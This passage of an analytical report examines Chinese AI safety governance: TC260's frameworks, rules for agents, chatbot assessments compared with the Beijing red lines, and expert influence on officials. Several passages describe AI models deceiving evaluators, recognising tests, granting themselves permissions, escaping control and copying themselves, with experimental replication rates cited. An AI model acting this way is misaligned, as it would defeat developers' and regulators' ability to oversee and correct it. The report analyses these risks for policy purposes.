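The third edition also explains the behaviour differently. In the first edition, from 2024, the imagined AI became self-aware and sought power, which a sceptical engineer could easily dismiss as science fiction. In the third, the model is trying to finish its task. Elsewhere, TC260 wrote that an agent might form the intention to launch a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal (正当的任务目标) that someone had given it. This explanation doesn't require the AI to be conscious or malicious. Bengio, Yao and their co-authors made much the same argument in Science when they warned that AI trained to achieve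 one thing may pursue another.

In 2024, TC260 listed six inherent risks of models and algorithms, such as bias and unreliable output, and none of them involved a model working against its users. In 2026, it included deception and refusal among the inherent risks. The same part of the text also mentions insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐), meaning that training has failed to make a model absorb safety rules. TC260 still describes an escape from human control as a secondary risk, one that AI might create for society at large, but it now treats some of the behaviour that could lead to such an escape as a present defect of the technology.

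This somewhat supports Arcesati's suggestion that the "inherent" risks in Xi's July speech might include alignment, although TC260 published the text two months later.

### Innovation comes first in all three editions

In the third edition, TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority (第一要务) and takes preventing safety risks as its starting point and ultimate purpose. The first edition made much the same two statements in the same order, though descriptions of AI became more alarming over the two years between the editions.

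The priority has practical effects. TC260 wants an "inclusive" attitude to AI research and products, and it recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. According to OhmyNews, the third edition provides for industry-specific entry conditions and for exempting participants from liability in some circumstances. This could be reasonable for a new medical chatbot, because the supervisor can end the trial if the chatbot gives bad advice. It would make less sense for a system that might copy itself to other computers, because the danger could continue after the trial ended.

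Wen argued in his interview that no fixed balance between safety and innovation is needed. He said regulators should match safety measures to the specific risks they find as the technology develops, and warned that innovation without safety could become destructive. This approach is sound for risks that cause small accidents first, but weaker against a sudden leap of the kind TC260 described in 2025, because regulators would have to act before they had found the risk.

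Open-weight models are a difficult case for the same reason. TC260 acknowledges in the third edition that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot fix a fault in every copy. It also criticises closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Both criticisms are fair, but only the problem with open models is impossible to fix after release.

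### Agents: staff files and operational loss of control

In the third edition, TC260 lists the risks of agents and robots separately, and Wen sees this as a sign of a structural shift in governance. In his view, earlier digital technology mostly copied the physical world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world. According to the table of contents of the Chinese version, an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine pages, while the countermeasures for all secondary risks, including escape from human control, take up about one.

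OhmyNews compares the appendix to a personnel system. An organisation would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A person would have to approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retired an agent, it would cancel the agent's credentials and clear any processes still running.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. The agent could read the stock list and place routine orders under its own name, but it could not open patients' records, and a pharmacist would have to approve an order for a large quantity of morphine. If the hospital replaced the agent, the old agent's password would stop working. These precautions would limit the damage from a faulty or hacked agent, and staff could check the log to see which agent had placed an order. They would be much less useful against an agent that gave itself new permissions, which TC260 says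 models may do. They also work only if whoever runs the agent is willing to follow them, and a criminal running an open-weight model would not be.

The May 2026 policy is a weightier document, issued by the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry. The Standard reports that it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. Developers are to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and to guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

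That last requirement, from three government bodies, closely resembles a recommendation TC260 had made eight months earlier. The appendix of its 2025 framework said people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The resemblance is consistent with Sheehan and Singer's view that the framework previews later rules, but the three bodies may have taken the idea from elsewhere, since Chinese diplomats had been calling for human control since 2023.

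"Operational loss of control" can be misread, because 失控 (loss of control) has no settled meaning in Chinese writing on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguished between a machine failing to work according to its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The first can happen without the second, as when a warehouse robot drives into a shelf but a worker can still switch it off. TC260 uses 失控 for a single robot that goes wrong and disrupts a whole fleet.

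The ministries' policy seems to be mainly about the first sense, since developers can block an agent and recover from its actions only if they still have some power over it. An example would be an agent that deleted a company's customer records, because the staff could suspend its account and restore a backup. It would be much harder to recover from the system in the 2024 framework, which copies itself and competes with people for control. The policy could still help to prevent such a case, because a developer who can detect and block small violations has a better chance of noticing when a more capable agent starts to escape.

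The Standard calls the document both a "policy" and "rules", but mentions no penalties of the kind that ministry rules carry. It is therefore safer to treat the document as a policy with considerable authority than as a law that a court would enforce.

A mandatory national standard for the safety of agents would go further. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory standards and may not sell products that fall short of them. In mid-September 2026, work on the standard had only begun. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard. It will bind nobody until the authorities adopt it. How well it protects against loss of control will depend on whether it requires tests for deception and resistance to shutdown or only for ordinary security faults.

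| Text | Who is behind it | Position in September 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, under CAC guidance | Published | None, though regulators can use it as a benchmark |
| Commentary on the second edition | An individual expert, on the CAC's website | Published | None |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry | Issued | Official direction to developers; no reported penalties |
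| Standard on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026 | National standards system | Published | Guidance only, as the letters GB/Z indicate |
| Standard on agents' safety | National standards system | Drafting under way | None yet; compulsory after adoption |

A general AI law might eventually fill some of the gaps. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. Research comes before drafting, so the standard on agents may well be issued first.

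Both the framework and a future standard will depend on good tests. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, admitted that compliance testing is still incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said that China urgently needs regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails.

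More tests of this kind would find many ordinary faults, and independent checks would make it harder for a company to hide bad results. But neither would necessarily expose a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Such a model might recognise and pass the company's assessment, the third party's verification and the regulator's spot check, in which case the three would give little more protection than one. Li said that testers should keep changing their tests' content and setting, which would make the tests harder for a model to recognise. Neither he nor Wang Zhiwei mentioned deceptive models in the remarks that 央广网 published, although both their institutions had just helped write a framework that warns about them.

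## The red lines compared with legal duties and company practice

A company must put a chatbot through a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. Unlike TC260's frameworks, the assessment has numerical pass marks, but it mainly tests whether the chatbot gives forbidden answers. Chinese official texts contain wording close to all five red lines that scientists drew in Beijing in March 2024, but the assessment does not require a developer to show that a model cannot cross them.

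### What the compulsory assessment tests

According to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the core of Chinese AI regulation is that companies file their algorithms with the regulator and carry out security assessments, while officials run campaigns against abuses. In the filing, companies explain what an algorithm does and how it works. The 2023 measures on generative AI make filing and assessment compulsory for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, which in practice covers most public chatbots.

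The pass marks come from a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge their assessments. It lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, violations of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

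These questions would identify a chatbot that insulted minorities or called for the overthrow of the government, but would not show whether the same model could copy itself when running as an agent with access to a server.

The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and run it internally for months before the assessment applies. The Ditchley signatories wanted developers to demonstrate safety during training as well. A company that breaks the measures risks a warning, an order to correct the problem or the suspension of its service.

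### The five red lines side by side

Most of the official wording in the table comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) and its third edition (2026). The fourth column covers duties in force in September 2026, when work on the mandatory standard for agents had only begun.

| Beijing red line | Nearest official wording | Legal force | What a developer must test or report | What is missing |
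|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI may copy itself (2024); AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (2026) | None | Nothing specific | A ban, a test and a result that would halt work |
| Power seeking | Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation (2026) | None for the framework; the May 2026 policy on agents gives official direction | No specific test; the policy tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour | A definition of too much power, and a penalty |
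| Assisting weapon development | AI may help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (2024) | None for the framework; other laws punish people who make such weapons | Nothing specific | A measure of how much a model helps |
| Cyberattacks | An agent may form the intention to attack and carry out the attack itself (2026) | None for the framework; other laws punish people who break into systems | Network operators must report serious incidents | A test of attacking ability before release |
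| Deception | A model may deceive its evaluators and hide its real abilities (2026) | None | Nothing specific | A test that the model cannot recognise, and a duty to report deception |

The red lines on weapons and cyberattacks have the most law behind them, but that law covers what people do. A hacker who uses AI to break into a bank commits a crime, just as he would with any other tool. TC260 also describes an agent that starts an attack on its own while doing a legitimate job, and models have already broken out of test environments and reached outside systems. Perhaps neither the user nor the developer intended such an intrusion, and a law that punishes deliberate hacking is a poor fit for it. The scientists' red line avoids this problem because it concerns a model's ability, which a developer can check before anyone is harmed.

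In official advice issued in 2024, TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. The London signatories asked for a narrower filter on biological knowledge 19 months later. TC260 also recommended that companies trace what people ultimately use an AI system for. This is feasible when customers use a model on the company's servers, but much harder once they have downloaded it.

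Nobody has to show that the filtering worked. CAICT concedes that companies find it hard to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons. It would be easier to devise a test of how much a model helps an untrained person make such weapons, and that test would be closer to what the scientists' red line requires.

### Autonomous replication, from warning to law

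The red line IDAIS published in March 2024 prohibits AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without human approval and help. Six months later, TC260 listed self-replication among the things AI might do in the future, but it did not say whether a developer may build a model that can do this.

As countermeasures for the group of risks that includes replication, TC260 advises developers to check training data and outputs for discrimination. It also calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public health. These controls might help an electricity company shut down a system that had begun to copy itself, but a laboratory could not use them to find out beforehand whether its model could do so. Elsewhere, TC260 tells developers to test their models regularly, try them in simulated environments and write detailed reports. Developers could include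 replication in those tests, but they could also leave it out and still follow the advice.

TC260 came closer to imposing a duty in the technical document behind the compulsory assessment. In the February 2024 version, it told companies to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But it did not include self-replication among the 31 risks to test for or set a pass mark for it.

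Suppose a company in Hangzhou finds that its new model, when told to keep a service running no matter what, copies itself to a second server in six trials out of ten. Under the scientists' proposals, the company would have to fix the problem and convince the regulator that the model could no longer copy itself. Under the 2023 measures, the company would test the model's answers, file its algorithm and launch, and the assessment would not cover the copying. If a copy later turned up on another company's server, the authorities might be able to use the Cybersecurity Law, but only after the model had spread.

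The example is plausible. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that an open-weight model from Alibaba made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials, and one from Meta did so in 50%. The researchers had given the models software tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment is evidence of ability, not of a wish to escape. One could also object that the researchers had approved the copying, but the models needed no human help with the steps, and anyone could already download both.

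The danger of replication has therefore been described, but there is no binding test for it, so there is no threshold and no penalty for exceeding it. The mandatory standard on agents could provide both if its drafters include such a test.

### Registration, proof, halts, inspections and emergency plans

Besides listing forbidden behaviour, the scientists called for registration, and an official text comes surprisingly close to their wording. IDAIS wanted registration above certain thresholds so that governments could see the most advanced AI on their territory and stop the distribution of dangerous models. Six months later, TC260 recommended that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those used in certain industries, but it gave no figure for the threshold. The compulsory filing depends instead on a service's influence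 on the public, so it covers a modest chatbot with millions of users but not a far more capable model that only the developer's own engineers use.

China partly meets the scientists' demand for proof of safety before release. Companies have to produce evidence before they launch, and the regulator can reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the scientists wanted, and the United States has no comparable federal requirement for chatbots. However, Chinese companies have to prove that their products answer acceptably, not that the models will stay within the red lines.

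No known Chinese rule sets a capability level at which a company must stop training, but the authorities have delayed launches. According to the Reuters report on China's preparations for AI escaping human control, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products after those rules took effect that August. This shows that the state can make companies wait to launch. It is weaker evidence that the state would halt development over a dangerous capability, because the companies could keep training while they waited for permission.

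International verification, which the scientists called for in both Beijing and Venice, is the demand furthest from Chinese policy. TC260 supports an AI governance body within the United Nations, shared best practices and jointly developed standards, but its section on international cooperation does not mention inspections. Reuters notes that Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

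Emergency planning is the closest match. TC260 recommended in 2024 that the authorities draw up plans for AI incidents, hold drills and share information about threats with developers. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. But TC260's advice doesn't include the agreed warning signs that the scientists proposed in Venice or set a level of danger that would trigger the plans.

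Some of the practical measures would also work better against ordinary failures than against a model's escape. TC260 wants developers to be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product. That helps when an update makes a medical chatbot unreliable, but it would not remove copies of itself that a model had placed elsewhere.

### What Chinese companies promise and publish

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a set of AI Safety Commitments that CAICT had drafted. CAICT reports that 22 companies had signed by January 2026. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The commitments cover risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety.

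In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their work, describing their safety teams, red-team tests (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and emergency procedures. They averaged fewer than three examples each for six commitments, so the disclosures cannot be a full account of any company's work. CAICT suggests that tests in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties could help ensure that what companies disclose is true and effective. This implies that such checks are probably not yet routine.

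CAICT cites Alibaba to illustrate how a company sets basic safety limits, which in Alibaba's case mainly cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It cites OpenAI to illustrate thresholds for frontier risks, and its examples of ways to catch a deceptive model come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other foreign organisations. Because the report is meant to draw on Chinese industrial practice, CAICT would presumably have used a Chinese company's threshold if a good example had been available, although companies may be doing work that they do not publish.

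Zhipu had made a more specific promise in May 2024, when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Companies that joined agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Every policy METR studied in its first comparison, in August 2024, contained capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication.

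The Chinese companies publish safety results, but mostly on subjects other than the red lines. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in Nature (2025) rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o, and found that it was safer when a separate system screened conversations. Zhipu's technical report on GLM-4.5 (2025) gave scores on questions about ethics, illegal activities, mental health, privacy and bias. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) described tests of several ways to trick the model into giving harmful or criminal answers. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a model that screens prompts and replies for categories such as violence and politically sensitive topics. Much of this resembles what the compulsory assessment covers. It is useful evidence of what the models will say to a user, but little evidence of whether they could replicate themselves.

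### A Chinese framework with red lines

Researchers, not the regulator or the large companies, have made the most detailed Chinese attempt to turn warnings into tests. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they have since updated. The framework describes how a developer should identify risks, set thresholds, test a model, judge the results and choose safeguards. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" is a level of risk that nobody should accept. The framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

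The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in the same month and found that none crossed a red line. On self-replication, most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, crossed it. Another round of tests, published in February 2026, again included self-replication.

The results seem to contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who had declared seven months earlier that models had crossed the replication line, partly because the two groups defined the line differently. The Fudan researchers asked whether a model could produce a working copy of itself. Under the Shanghai framework, the line also depends on where people deploy a model and what might turn its ability into harm, so a model can copy itself in a laboratory without crossing it. Both definitions are reasonable, but a regulator enforcing a ban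 would have to choose one.

The framework shows that the scientists' red lines can become tests with thresholds, and that an institution with state backing is willing to publish the results. The framework is not binding, so a company whose model crossed the laboratory's red line would have no legal duty under it to delay the release.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and preparation for existential risks. They relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

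| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F in the summer of 2025. In December they were still well behind the three leaders, but level with two of the largest American developers. The index did not grade Moonshot.

The method puts Chinese companies at some disadvantage because it rewards voluntary policies and openness. The institute acknowledged in its summer edition that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. This objection is stronger for content than for replication or deception, on which Chinese law requires so little. The institute also campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so it is not neutral, though it left the grading to outside experts. No company,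 Chinese or American, received more than a D on existential safety, the area most relevant to the Beijing red lines.

### The same words for different rules

Chinese institutions also use the term "red line" (红线) for rules that have little to do with the Beijing statement. CAICT, with more than 30 partners, runs a safety benchmark of over a million test items. Its three main parts are data security, social ethics and 底线红线 ("bottom lines and red lines"). CAICT says an earlier round of tests, on content, data security and ethics, would help companies keep to their compliance lines. A newer version adds frontier risks as one of five areas. A company could therefore truthfully say that it tests for red lines without having tested for any of the Beijing statement's five.

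Where the official wording describes the same danger, as with replication and deception, it is good evidence that the regulator's experts know about the problem and take it seriously enough to write down. It also gives people drafting later standards a starting point. OhmyNews describes a sequence from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry and finally to companies' own grading of risks. Standards can also begin in industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, and even industry or national ones.

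The rules on chatbots show how quickly officials can set requirements. The measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and TC260 published the pass marks for the assessment by February 2024. TC260 first described AI copying itself and seizing control in September 2024, but two years later companies still did not have to test for it. Priorities probably explain much of the difference, since the Party has long treated control of information as essential to its rule. But replication is also harder to test than a chatbot's answers, and two groups of researchers in Shanghai did not agree on what would count as crossing the red line.

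## How scientists' warnings reach Chinese officials

In 2021 an expert advisory committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan chaired the committee, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Xi made the same demand in July 2026, which is the clearest known case of experts' wording reappearing in a leader's speech. Nobody has similarly traced a warning about extinction from experts to a leader's speech.

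### Posts and access

| Person | Posts that matter here | Whom the posts reach |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Chaired the science ministry's committee; advises the State Council; heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Ministries and the cabinet |
| Zeng Yi | Member of the same committee; heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; served on the UN's advisory body on AI | The science ministry, Beijing's city government and the UN |
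| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Leaders who respect his scientific work; no known government committee on AI |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report of 2025 | Companies and foreign scientists |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Diplomats and American think tanks |
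| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Officials and developers who want models tested |

Expert committees give scholars a chance to write the first draft of a government text. The ministry can cut whatever it dislikes, but later drafters can reuse any phrase it keeps. Experts also borrow phrases from officials, and they have good reason to if they want officials to listen. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability, two years after the State Council had put both words in its national plan.

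**Lectures to the Politburo** offer the most direct access, but none of the four scientists is known to have given one on AI. The content of the lectures remains secret, but state media named Gao Wen, who opposes slowing AI down, as the lecturer in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT spoke at the January 2026 session on future industries.

Universities and think tanks send ministries and leaders unpublished papers called **internal reports** (内参). If a leader writes a comment in the margin, officials may treat it as an instruction. Xue's institute has made recommendations on domestic AI governance, but outsiders can't tell whether any internal report discussed human extinction. The scientists could therefore have more influence than public texts show.

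Officials have had the chance to hear the warning in public. At the 2024 World AI Conference, which the government helps to organise, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". This is blunter than the IDAIS statements he has signed, but he was still able to speak at the conference again in 2025 and 2026.

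**University institutes** connect these routes. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua as the centre of the network because Yao, Xue, Zhang and Fu all work there. They also say that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities close to national goals. A Tsinghua professor can reach a ministry more easily than an independent campaigner, but has less freedom to oppose what the ministry wants.

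Semi-official diplomacy lets people without government posts discuss ideas that diplomats cannot yet endorse. Fu's centre has held long-running talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. The IDAIS organisers also keep in touch between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, their chief executive took a delegation to Yao's college, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

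### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Chinese experts began to want one in China. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. In July, the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some observers took this as encouragement, especially after a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily that China needed research on "frontier safety technology".

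Several groups then seem to have competed to become China's AI safety institute. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". An international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco that November. China was not among its ten initial members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions.

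The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brought existing institutions together, so the government did not have to pick one. Its Chinese name uses "network" (网络) instead of "association" and puts "development" before "safety".

The association launched in February 2025, although MIRI gives the date as June. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association's website on 6 February and gave 11 February as the expected date of its inaugural event in Paris. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) also dates the official launch to the Paris summit that month. MIRI may have confused the launch with the 16 June publication of Singer and colleagues' paper, which it cites for the association's leadership.

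The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both of which belong to the industry ministry.

Zeng's own safety institute in Beijing was not on the list. DigiChina found that the association's website listed ten experts but no director. DigiChina also saw no clear sign that the association was a government office.

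Fu Ying wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues thought the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission. The head of one of the commission's centres spoke at a plenary that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). This is consistent with Singer and colleagues' guess, but a deputy mayor of Shanghai spoke too, and a speech does not prove sponsorship.

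### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes, holds meetings and gives its members a common platform for advising the government, but it doesn't test models. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

Some of its members, including CAICT, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models. Their tests range from checking whether a model damages China's image to checking whether it can help someone make dangerous chemicals. Zhou's Shanghai laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform for comparing models on hundreds of benchmarks. Because the laboratory trains large models itself, its engineers know more about how such systems fail than testers who only type in questions.

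But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory's findings also don't automatically affect regulatory approval. If Zhou's staff suspected that a rival's next model could copy itself, they would probably need the company's cooperation to check before release. They would also be judging a competitor, which would make it harder for them to act as independent inspectors.

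At the 2025 plenary, CAICT and other members released a new framework of commitments for companies. The framework added frontier risks and international cooperation to the promises the industry alliance made in December 2024. This shows that CnAISDA can help put a subject on the industry's agenda, but the commitments are voluntary.

### CnAISDA beside the new intergovernmental organisation

The September 2025 Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That had not happened by the summer of 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Two days later, CnAISDA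 held its own closed-door meeting in Shanghai, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad and science officials from foreign embassies.

WAICO's members are states, and its main planned work is training and infrastructure for developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that eight more countries joined soon after the signing, but that its leadership was still undecided. No major Western democracy was among the founders. CnAISDA consists of research institutions, and its July meeting was about how to evaluate frontier models and recognise other countries' standards. Yao opened the meeting by warning of misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion".

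British or American specialists who want to discuss loss of control still have a reason to go to CnAISDA. WAICO has far more diplomatic authority and could take over that discussion if its members decide to work on safety standards.

### An AI "Chernobyl" at the Central Party School

Scholars at Party and state institutions also discuss worst cases independently of the four scientists. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu compares an extreme AI accident to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and the paper appeared in the journal China Soft Science.

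Weng argues that ordinary risk management deals with how a danger develops and what damage it does. He thinks AI regulators should also examine the system that creates the danger and the effects on later generations. His worst case is AI escaping human control and causing values, technology and social order to collapse. He wants designers to treat this as certain, however unlikely it is, and to build defences against it in advance.

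Some of his proposals are severe:

- Important systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like the relay that trips an electrical circuit.
- Models able to write code on their own would undergo monthly audits, and owners of robots would pay a deposit in proportion to the damage the machines could do.
- If any region detected an extreme risk in one system, the authorities could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide until tests were complete.
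- Developers would be liable for life for extreme harm.

Weng ends by suggesting that a group of people live entirely apart from AI so that it can't learn how they think, an idea from the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels. He does not explain how rival governments would reach the agreement needed for a worldwide freeze. He warns that people could become slaves to AI, which would be an existential harm even if nobody died, but he does not argue that AI will kill everyone.

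He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea of runaway self-improvement, and a paper led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for the idea of AI defeating its designers' intentions. He doesn't cite Yao, Zeng, Xue or any IDAIS statement. Worst-case thinking can evidently reach a Party institution directly from foreign books and papers.

The school's name makes the paper look more authoritative than it is. A national social science grant supported the research and an established policy journal accepted the paper, so the subject is plainly respectable. But one student's article does not express the school's position, and there is no sign that a leader read it. TC260 recommended circuit breakers three months later, but Zhang Jun had already asked for a stop button in 2023, so the idea may not have come from Weng.

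### Superintelligence at Fudan

The 2026 report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, has more institutional support. The team's centre at Fudan University was launched at the opening ceremony of the 2025 World AI Conference, according to the university. The report's expert advisers include Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute and a scholar from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Unlike Weng, the team cites the open letters that Chinese scientists signed, including the call for red lines and the statement on superintelligence.

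The report describes the risk from superintelligence as "existential", but mostly in the philosophical sense that superintelligence would transform how people exist and live together. This transformation could include extinction or lasting subjection, but also close cooperation with machines. A reader who only searched for the word would therefore overestimate how closely the report agrees with Yao and Zeng.

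The report's remedy is an ethical contract between people and machines. Software would watch for conflicts, suspend any it could not resolve and pass them to humans for a decision. This might work with a machine that keeps to the contract, but the report's opening summary does not explain what would make a superintelligence with other goals keep to it, which is the problem that worries Zeng.

Fan's involvement connects the team to people who write standards, but an adviser may not agree with a report, and the team's main concept, "spherical risk", would be hard to turn into a test. Both works are good evidence that Chinese scholars can openly discuss the loss of human dominance, but weak evidence of what ministries intend to do about it.

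### Comparing the wording

If the scientists influenced officials, their ideas should first appear in official texts after the scientists proposed them. The table compares the dates.

| Idea | Experts' text | Later official text | Earlier official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always under human control | Xue's committee, 2021 | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023; Xi, July 2026 | None known |
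| Risk warnings and emergency response | IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Politburo session, April 2025 | Zhang Jun, July 2023 |
| Registration of highly capable models | IDAIS Ditchley and Beijing, October 2023 and March 2024 | TC260, September 2024 | None known in China |
| AI that deceives people or copies itself | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | TC260, September 2024 and September 2026 | TC260, February 2024 |
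| Catastrophic danger to humanity | IDAIS Ditchley and Beijing; CnAISDA, February 2025 | TC260, September 2026 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023, on catastrophic harm |

Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced the Politburo in April 2025, when Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The wording is weak evidence of that influence, because Zhang Jun had asked for warning and response mechanisms before the first IDAIS meeting, and China's Emergency Response Law of 2007 already had chapters on monitoring, warning and response. Officials could have applied a procedure they used for floods and epidemics to AI.

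Self-replication is also weaker evidence of the scientists' influence than it first appears. TC260 first cautioned companies about it in February 2024, a month before the scientists met in Beijing, so their red lines cannot have been the source, though the same experts might have advised both groups.

TC260's registration proposal is better evidence of the scientists' influence, because it closely resembles their own. But the committee also had foreign examples to follow. In October 2023 the United States had required developers to report very large training runs, and the European Union was preparing its own rules for the most powerful models.

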